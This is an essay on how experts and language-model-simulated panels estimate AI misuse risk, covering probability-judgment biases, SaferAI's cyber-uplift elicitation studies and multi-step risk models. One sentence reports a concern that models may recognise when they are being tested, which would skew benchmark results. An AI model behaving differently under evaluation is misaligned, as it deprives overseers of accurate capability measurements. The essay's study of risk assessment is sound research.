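Medical training does not reliably prevent base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. In 1978, researchers told 60 students and doctors at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that one person in 1,000 has and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it. The most common answer was 95%.

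Experts can also neglect the base rate when they judge how much a model helps. Suppose 2% of novices who attempt a harmful task succeed, and a clear written plan is three times as common among those who succeed as among those who fail. A novice with a clear plan then has about a 6% chance of success. Experts who ignore the 2%, in effect treating success and failure as equally likely beforehand, would say 75%. If the model writes clear plans, they will greatly overestimate its effect. Where harm is already common, as with online fraud, neglecting the base rate can lead them to underestimate the risk.

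### Very small probabilities

Many of the probabilities behind safety thresholds are well below 1%, and few people have any practice with such numbers. *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, by Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson, reports five experiments in which people made systematic errors when converting proportions below 1% between decimals, relative frequencies and displays of dots. An expert may therefore have a fairly good sense of how rare something is and still write down the wrong number.

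The answer form can make this worse. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche judgments in Scotland, participants answered with a slider that accepted only whole numbers. The restriction probably did little harm there because the median answers for the five danger levels ranged from 5 to 90. But an expert who believes that a model raises a yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.6% could not enter either number on such a slider. If the expert enters 1% both times because zero seems wrong, the model appears to add no risk.

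A survey linked to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 to collect estimates of catastrophic risks from experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

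The institute then questioned people from the same sample again. It showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. With eight billion people alive, the fall in the extinction median reduces expected deaths from 400 million to about 530.

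The institute switched to the odds format and added the examples at the same time, so either or both could have caused this fall. Several of the examples were tiny probabilities, which may have acted as anchors. The examples may also have taught people about the scale, so that those who had written 5% to mean "very unlikely" chose a number closer to what they meant. The format could have had its own effect, since people who write percentages tend to choose whole numbers, while "1 in X" makes it easy to add zeros. And because the respondents were answering for a second time, some may have assumed that their first answer was wrong. To separate these effects, researchers would have to assign people at random to percentages or odds, with or without examples, and ask each person only once.

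In a further test, the institute removed the lowest examples and asked again, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He could not say whether these people were badly calibrated or only wanted to express that the risk was very low. Either way, the lowest number people see can become their answer. The lowest option in a survey Anthropic gave its staff raises the same concern.

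Examples can also make an answer more accurate. In the same interview, Rodriguez guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that the figure for lightning is 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but researchers can test which examples help by repeating this exercise with many people and many known risks. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers.

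Other experiments help explain why the format might matter. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, report that a risk of "1 in 50" seems larger to people than the identical "20 in 1,000". From ten experiments, they concluded that the main reason is availability, meaning that "1 in 50" makes it easier to think of an example. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes a survey in which 2,500 people rated how high five risks of dying from the disease were. Their ratings of the same risk depended on whether they saw a percentage or one of three kinds of frequency.

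Savadori and Pighin's finding could explain why people who answered in odds gave lower numbers in the tournament survey. If 1 in 1,000 feels larger than 0.1%, someone who wants to express a tiny risk will need a larger X in "1 in X". But this effect is usually small to medium, so it seems unlikely to explain most of a 750,000-fold change.

### Would experts change their answers as much?

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, replying to a reader in a personal capacity, argued that the public's answers about extinction may be unusually easy to move because members of the public have rarely thought about it before taking a survey. The employee thought the format had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities.

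This seems right, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor only a hundredth as large as in the public survey, their 6% would become about 1 in 125,000. Karger said in the 2024 interview that the institute had not yet tried the method on experts or superforecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), which reports the tournament's results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

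Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how much wording affects experts' estimates, though not their estimates of tiny probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked a random half of its participants for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and the rest for the year by which the probability would reach a given level. In the 2016 survey of the same series, the median answer from researchers asked for a year was a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task within 40 years. The median from those asked for the probability within 40 years was 30%. The groups were chosen at random, so the wording alone probably explains most of the difference.

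In the later survey, participants also gave very different dates for two closely related events. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not expect the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap shows how much a specialist's forecast can depend on how the event is described.

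A company could ask its experts in both ways and look for contradictions. It could also choose the more dependable format, if there is one. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two formats. One asks for the probability that a quantity falls within set limits, and the other asks for the values that the quantity has a given chance of staying below. They found answers in the second format more reliable, but reliability here means consistency, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

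### Words in place of numbers

A label such as "very low" leaves readers to guess the number, and even the people who chose the label may have different numbers in mind. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, later asked them what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Experiments have found similar disagreement about single words. In one comparison, the middle half of people's readings of "possible" spanned 43 percentage points.

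Adding a number to a verbal probability reduces the word's influence but doesn't remove it. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared descriptions with and without numbers. People who read that a side effect was "very common" put its probability at about 75% on average. People who read "very common, 40 out of 100" put it at about 54%, still well above the stated 40%. Adding the number halved the average error, from 36 points to 18.

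Printing a range beside the words also helps. In a 24-country study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the UN climate panel's probability terms more as the panel intended when the sentence itself contained the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", than when they had to consult a separate table. Without the range in the sentence, people tended to read the terms as less extreme than intended, for example by giving "very unlikely" too high a probability.

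If readers of Anthropic's reports do the same with "very low", they will think the risk is higher than its experts believe. But a range can correct this only if it is narrow enough. The climate panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%, so yearly risks of 0.6%, 0.2% and one in a million would all get the same label. For safety thresholds, companies would need several terms below 1%, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, and they would have to choose the ranges before their experts give any estimates.

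## What goes wrong when test scores are turned into probabilities?

Experts usually start from a model's test scores when they judge how much it would help an attacker. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, asked a small group of cybersecurity experts to do this. SaferAI published individual answers, so readers can trace where the final numbers came from.

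### The workshop

The pilot covered one step of an attack on a large company. In the scenario, a criminal group has already got in by deceiving employees and must now create malicious software and get it running. The experts estimated the probability that a group using a language model would succeed at this step. The organisers told them to assume that the group had got past the model's safeguards.

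The organisers used Cybench, a public test of 40 security puzzles, to describe how capable the model was. Cybench gives the fastest human team's time for each puzzle. The organisers picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and presented them from shortest to longest. For each one, the experts had to assume it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve. They also received a baseline of 25% for the group's chance of success without a model, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

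SaferAI invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and nine took part, but two of these left after the first hour. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down a first estimate, five to see and discuss the others' answers, and two and a half to revise their own. The procedure followed the IDEA protocol, which does not require experts to agree. Seven people answered every question, but the organisers excluded two of them after later conversations confirmed that they had misread what was asked.

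### What the experts answered

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole test would raise it to 40–65%. The table lists the answers behind these figures, in percent, from low to high. It includes two experts who stopped after the second puzzle, presumably the two who left early. It seems to omit the two excluded experts, so readers can't check how much excluding them changed the result.

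| Fastest human time | Group A, first answers | Group A, after discussion | Group B, first answers | Group B, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 min | 27, 28, 30, 35 | 28, 28, 28, 29 | 25, 25.5, 75 | 25.5, 25.5, 30 |
| 42 min | 35, 40, 42, 55 | 35, 41, 45, 45 | 25.1, 27, 30 | 27, 28, 28 |
| 2 h 3 min | 30, 40, 50 | 32, 40, 45 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| 4 h 4 min | 40, 55, 60 | 55, 60, 60 | 32, 35 | 33, 33 |
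| 5 h 30 min | 65, 70, 75 | 70, 70, 75 | 37, 38 | 38, 38 |

The experts changed 19 of their 29 answers after discussion, but only four by more than five points. The largest change came on the easiest puzzle, where one member of Group B went from 75% to 30% after the other two had said 25% and 25.5%. This person gave no reason for either number, and may have misread the question at first or been reluctant to stand out. In Group A, one expert moved from 40% to 55% on the fourth puzzle, where the other two had answered 55% and 60%.

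The five experts' final answers on the hardest puzzle average 58%, but three said 70% or 75% and two said 38%, so none fell within the published range of 40–65%. Group A's average uplift was about 47 percentage points and Group B's was 13. A company with a 20-point limit on uplift would restrict the model if it relied on Group A's estimates and release it if it relied on Group B's.

### What may have distorted the answers

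The baseline probably anchored the experts' answers. All 58 numbers in the table are 25% or higher, and answers such as 25.1% and 25.5% are small adjustments to the 25% the organisers had supplied. Such anchoring would make the uplift look too small, and if the forecasters' 25% was wrong, the error affected everyone's answers. Murray and colleagues do not discuss this. It is an inference from the pattern of answers and general research on anchoring, and the pilot had no comparison group that could confirm it. SaferAI could have created one by asking some experts for their own baseline before showing them the forecasters'.

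The order of the puzzles may have raised participants' estimates. Some participants told the organisers they felt inclined to go higher each time because each puzzle was harder than the last. This evidence is self-reported, and nobody measured the size of the effect. Measuring it is hard because there is also a logical reason for estimates to rise. A model that can solve a harder puzzle as well as all the easier ones should help an attacker at least as much as a model that can solve only the easier ones.

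Two of the three Group A experts who finished resisted the order effect and lowered their answers between the second puzzle and the third, from 45% to 40% and from 35% to 32%. One explained that the third puzzle was more tedious than creative, so the long solving time did not impress them. Researchers could remove this effect by giving each expert a single puzzle chosen at random, but they would need far more experts than SaferAI had.

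Murray and colleagues saw that participants understood the question differently. Participants asked how well the company defended itself, how skilled the criminals were at using language models, and how much time they had. The question also did not specify whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had managed it once. Two experts with the same opinion of the model might give different probabilities because one pictures a well-defended bank and the other a company that rarely updates its software, and this can look like disagreement about AI. The organisers excluded the two people they had confirmed misread the question, but noticed that several others were answering under slightly different assumptions.

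They also observed that the groups had settled on opposite lines of reasoning. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that real attacks require people to handle many connected problems rather than one isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively.

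It is less clear that the discussions caused the split. One member of Group B wrote, on the last puzzle, that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. But the two Group B experts who finished had already answered 25% and 25.5% on the first puzzle, before discussing it, and everyone in Group A had started higher. If five people with fixed opinions are randomly divided into a group of three and a group of two, there is a one in five chance that the groups' opinions won't overlap, so chance could explain part of the gap. Whatever caused the gap, the five final answers contain less information than five independent opinions would, because the experts had heard each other's arguments four times before the last puzzle.

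### The inference gap

Both groups accepted that the imagined model could solve the puzzles, but they disagreed about what this would mean outside the test. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap, the distance between what a test measures and the real-world harm that people use it to judge. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from having too few.

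The gap between test puzzles and real attacks can distort estimates in either direction. A puzzle has a known solution and no defender watching for intruders, so a high score may overstate what a model could do in a real attack. But a model that fails a puzzle might still save a skilled criminal several days of work, and an expert who looks only at the score would miss this.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report similar concerns from a workshop with 22 experts. They conclude that benchmarks, meaning standard tests such as Cybench, are most useful for showing whether an ability exists, and are poor measures of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Participants also worried that models may recognise when they are being tested and that developers may report results selectively, either of which would make the score a poor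 guide even to what the model can do.

Murray and colleagues recommend tests that come closer to the real activity, rather than more puzzles of the same kind, which they think won't help. Their best example is studies that measure uplift directly. Jackson and colleagues describe a step in this direction, the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for more open-ended tests. A company would still have to judge how closely a simulated network resembles the ones criminals attack, but this should be easier than the judgment Groups A and B faced.

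The pilot's second recommendation is to combine tests that have different weaknesses. For example, puzzles may overstate a model's usefulness because nobody is defending the target, while records of real attacks may understate it because investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. If both showed a large uplift, that would be much stronger evidence than high scores on two sets of puzzles. Murray and colleagues also want researchers to study why experts disagree about whether a test is valid. In the pilot, such a study might have started with the claim that few criminals can use a model well, which researchers could at least partly check.

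A better measure of difficulty would help too, since solving time is a crude one. The fastest human team took almost three times as long on the third puzzle as on the second, but the average final answer from the five experts who finished was 36% for the second and 35% for the third. They seem to have judged the puzzles by their content and discounted the solving time.

### More time and more questions

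SaferAI's much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), covers nine attack scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one, a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals lock or steal the victim's data and demand payment. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed. In each round, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates in total. For each estimate they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

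More time did not remove the problems. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined model became more able. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while these quantities have no such limit.

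SaferAI also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect of people who know their colleagues disagree with them. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. When an expert's correlation is as low as 0.08, a company can learn very little from a narrow range about how much to trust the answer.

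For the baselines, SaferAI's researchers wrote a full set of numbers for each scenario and asked an expert to review it. They acknowledge that a reviewer may anchor on those numbers. Jakub Krys, who co-wrote the study, has said that the inference gap also appeared again. Some experts said that a test task they received was not really relevant to the attack step they had to estimate.

### Language models in place of experts

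Human experts were too slow and expensive for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI simulated them with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and gave each one to the model, along with the baseline and a description of the test task. SaferAI told the model to break the task into steps, consider how relevant the abilities were, and give an estimate and a range. The simulated experts answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked all the answers for implausible ones.

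SaferAI compared the simulation with the nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These differences grow when the risk model multiplies quantities together. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger than the simulated one, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans were closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

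The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and they sometimes estimated less uplift from a model that could solve harder tasks. SaferAI suggests explanations other than error for these lower estimates, for instance that the language model gave more weight to each task's relevance. It also notes that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates. This is the same order effect as in the pilot, and again there was no comparison group to measure it.

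In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated panel's answers implied that the AI of the time reduced the risk. One reason the language model generated was that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, which is possible. But SaferAI also found that the simulated ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ones, and this alone can make a risk appear to fall. For example, suppose that in the baseline an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $20 million, so the expected cost is $2.9 million. If a simulated expert then raises the usual cost to $1.2 million to account for AI but leaves out the rare expensive case, the expected cost appears to fall by more than half.

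*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of five experts simulated by language models, who discussed their answers through a mediator that was also a language model. Rerunning the pilot with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. Across the five puzzles, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers differed from Group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average. Group B's differed from Group A's by 16.6 points, so the panel was closer to Group A than Group B was, but at least 11.6 points away from Group B. A panel based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates, which differed from Group A's by 12.8 points on average. Neither panel reproduced Group B's doubts about what the puzzles show, and those doubts may have been justified.

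In the ransomware scenario, some quantities varied greatly with the choice of language model. The baseline was ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year. The table shows the median answers after discussion for the most capable hypothetical AI, along with their product, the total number of attempts.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
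| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates differed almost twentyfold. A company could not tell from their explanations which estimate to believe. The direction of the error can depend on which model simulates the experts, so the low quantities that SaferAI got from Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't show that simulated experts generally estimate too low.

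Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on questions with known answers. They withheld one AI system's score on a security test and asked the panels to predict it from the other systems' scores. The two panels' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels predicted well, but a panel could do this without knowing how much a high score helps a criminal. Even on these questions, the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test and the model.

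### Are simulated experts independent?

One question in the ransomware study shows how simulated experts can make the same mistake. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The question was about the average ransom, but its wording could refer to paying victims or to all victims. The human experts took it to mean paying victims, as SaferAI intended. In both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five simulated experts started instead from about $165,000, the average across all victims (30% of $550,000), even though they had been assigned different backgrounds, such as malware specialist and intelligence analyst.

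Discussion made this worse in the Claude panel. The one simulated expert that read the question as intended had first answered $575,000. After the mediator reported an average of $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated experts gave first answers within 6% of $550,000. This is a good reason to use such panels to find ambiguous questions before human experts see them, since a rerun costs a few dollars and the recorded reasoning shows how the model interpreted the question.

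The simulated experts' imaginary backgrounds generally seem to matter less than which language model simulates them. In the ransomware study, estimates from different experts simulated by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same expert simulated by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between experts shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

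Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of asking more people:

effective number of answers = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Let ρ be the correlation, across many questions, between the errors of any two answers. Thirty answers are worth thirty independent ones if ρ is 0, but only one if ρ is 1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured ρ for 15 fairly small models that estimated quantities with known values. For repeated answers from the same model, ρ was typically about 0.91, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. When the models debated their answers for three rounds, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared did not change.

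Using different models helps a little. In the same study, the correlation between answers from two different models was 0.59, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Panels that mixed five models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than panels that each used only one of those models, but no mixture did better than its best member. The models were much smaller than those used by SaferAI and by Lorenz and Fritz, and they weren't given imaginary backgrounds, so the figures may not apply to simulated experts.

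Better models may be less independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models that were individually accurate, and among those from the same developer. A company that picked the best available models for its panel would therefore tend to pick ones that make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can reduce a panel's accuracy. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

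Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because each error is measured against a yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief. But this can't explain why all three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

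If language models learned their errors from human writing, they could share those errors with the human experts they are meant to replace. Spiro compared the models' biases by subject with those in human forecasts made before ChatGPT existed. The two were strongly correlated, at 0.87, which suggests that the models picked up human biases from their training texts. The evidence is weak because the comparison covered only five subject areas and the similarity disappeared in later human forecasts.

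Lorenz and Fritz took precautions against models repeating answers from their training data. SaferAI published both of its studies after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so these models can't have memorised the experts' answers. Lorenz and Fritz also asked the models to recall AI systems' Cybench scores without any other information. The errors were roughly three to four times as large as when the models could reason from the other systems' scores, so memory alone does not explain their accuracy. Newer models may well have been trained on the SaferAI studies, and a close match with the experts' answers would then mean very little.

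Even if a model's training data excludes those answers, it includes many of the same security reports and arguments that the experts have read. If those sources exaggerate how easily criminals could use AI, or miss a way they could use it, the human and simulated panels may agree closely and both be wrong.

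## Does splitting a risk into steps make the estimate better?

Nobody has much experience of catastrophic attacks, but a security specialist may know well how often criminals get past a company's email filter. To use such knowledge in a risk model, an analyst divides an attack into parts, collects an estimate for each and calculates the overall risk. SaferAI's ransomware study worked this way, so its experts had to estimate ten quantities instead of one. However, the calculation can magnify errors in the estimates, and it can't make up for anything the analyst left out.

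### How the models multiply

In the method that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI, analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For each scenario they collect estimates of the attempts per year, the probability of success at every step and the damage per success, without AI and then with it. Each estimate comes with a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together. The result is a spread of possible yearly damage, which a company can compare with a risk threshold.

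Anterola and colleagues use the same structure and write out the rule for the steps. If an attack requires all of them, then

probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

This rule is exact even when the steps are closely related, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The probability for step 3, for example, must describe only attackers who have got through steps 1 and 2. Where any one of several routes is enough, the analyst instead multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and an unrelated 20% chance through a software flaw, the chance of getting in at all is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

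Righetti's bioterrorism model has six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. The table shows the parameters that matter most for AI's effect.

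| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to do the laboratory work, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to do it, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

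With AI, the number of people capable of such an attack rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. But the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people are outside the group that Righetti considers most likely to try. A model that used one average for everybody would not have shown this difference.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without AI (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%), similar to Righetti's but somewhat lower. This is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers, which may have anchored them, and they estimated values for the parameters Righetti had chosen.

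Righetti's model gives 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, but these figures are medians from the simulation, and the range with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year with AI. A company that limits expected harm should compare the mean with its limit.

### Small errors in a long chain

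If an attack has five steps, each with a true conditional probability of 0.2, the chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If experts estimate 0.3 for every step, the product is 0.243%, which is 7.6 times the true value. A reviewer who checked the five estimates one at a time would probably accept them all, because none of them looks unreasonable.

Random errors distort the product much less because they partly cancel. If each of five answers is typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently and in either direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.5 (1.5 to the power of √5). An expert who guesses the probability of a rare catastrophe directly could easily be off by more than that, so splitting the risk should help when the errors are independent. The case for splitting is much weaker when a shared baseline or a misleading test score biases every answer in the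 same direction.

Real uplift compounds in the same way. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 at each of five steps makes the whole attack 7.6 times as likely to succeed. A company that asks only whether the uplift at any single step is "significant" could therefore miss a large increase in risk.

The arithmetic also limits how much confidence a company can have in a chain of safety claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a company would have to be 99.3% confident in each component, a level at which few experts are well calibrated. With 95% confidence in each, it would have only about 70% overall. These figures assume that the components are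 independent, and a company can do better if it has several separate arguments for the same claim.

### Attackers who pass one step tend to pass the next

Now suppose that attackers differ in skill. One in ten succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, and the rest succeed with probability 0.122. The average across all attackers is still 0.2 at each step, so experts who answer "20%" for each of the five steps are right about that average. The table shows the progress of 10,000 attackers through the five steps.

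| Step | Attackers who reach it | Skilled share of them | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 1,998 | 45% | 47% |
| 3 | 944 | 86% | 79% |
| 4 | 745 | 98% | 88% |
| 5 | 658 | nearly 100% | 90% |

Of 10,000 attackers, about 590 (5.9%) complete the attack. Multiplying the average success rates for each step gives 0.032%, or about three attackers, which is roughly 185 times too low. The experts gave unconditional probabilities, but the multiplication rule requires the probability of passing each step given success at the earlier ones. By step 3, most of the unskilled attackers have failed, so a figure for the average attacker no longer describes those who remain.

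The estimate of uplift can be wrong in the opposite direction, coming out too high. If a model raises the unskilled attackers' chances from 0.122 to 0.3 at each step and does nothing for the skilled ones, the true probability of success rises from 5.9% to 6.1%. The average per step rises from 0.2 to 0.36, so the product of the averages rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. The analyst would report a 19-fold rise when the risk has grown by about 4%. Even in percentage points, the reported increase is more than twice the true one.

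In August 2015, Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages has shown strengths that should raise the estimate for the sixth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". He added that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. If an expert never goes above 90%, ten practically certain steps get a combined probability of at most 35%.

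Published risk models only partly address this problem. Anterola and colleagues define their step probabilities as conditional, but acknowledge that the numbers do not vary with the attacker's skill and that their model leaves out correlation between stages. SaferAI fixes the type of attacker in each scenario, which removes the largest differences between attackers but not those within a type, such as between two criminal gangs. Righetti's three groups serve the same purpose. Separating attackers by skill seems more practical than asking for conditional probabilities directly, which would require an expert to work out which attackers are still left at step 4.

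### Detailed stories and longer lists

Asking directly for the probability of a whole attack can also produce errors. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row when 90% of the marbles were red (a 48% chance) to a bet on drawing red once when half were red (50%). They also preferred the 50% bet to one on drawing red at least once in seven tries when 10% were red (52%). People seem to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will work and underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes will. Calculating the total from the probabilities of its parts avoids both mistakes.

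Splitting a risk into steps prevents the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second event cannot be more likely, because it requires the first to happen too, but the invasion supplies a reason for the suspension and makes it easier to imagine.

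A threat scenario with a motive and a plan can seem more likely than "a successful attack" with no details. If an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, the result can't exceed any one of them, but a good story may still raise the expert's estimate for each step.

Splitting a risk into alternatives rather than steps tends to push the total up. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgement in Medicine*, found it in doctors too. They described a patient to 52 physicians and asked each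 for the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers added up to 164%, although exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen. A company that gives each pathway to a different team and adds their estimates should expect some inflation.

Estimates also depend on how an analyst groups the alternatives, an effect called partition dependence. People who know little about a question tend to start by dividing the probability equally among the options they see, and then adjust too little. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week, and others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and pulled answers towards one half, while the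 second suggests seven and pulled them towards one seventh. If a form lists biological attacks as one of four kinds of catastrophe, an equal division gives them a quarter of the total probability. If the form splits biological attacks into three categories and keeps the other three kinds of catastrophe as they were, an equal division gives biological attacks half.

### Causes missing from the list

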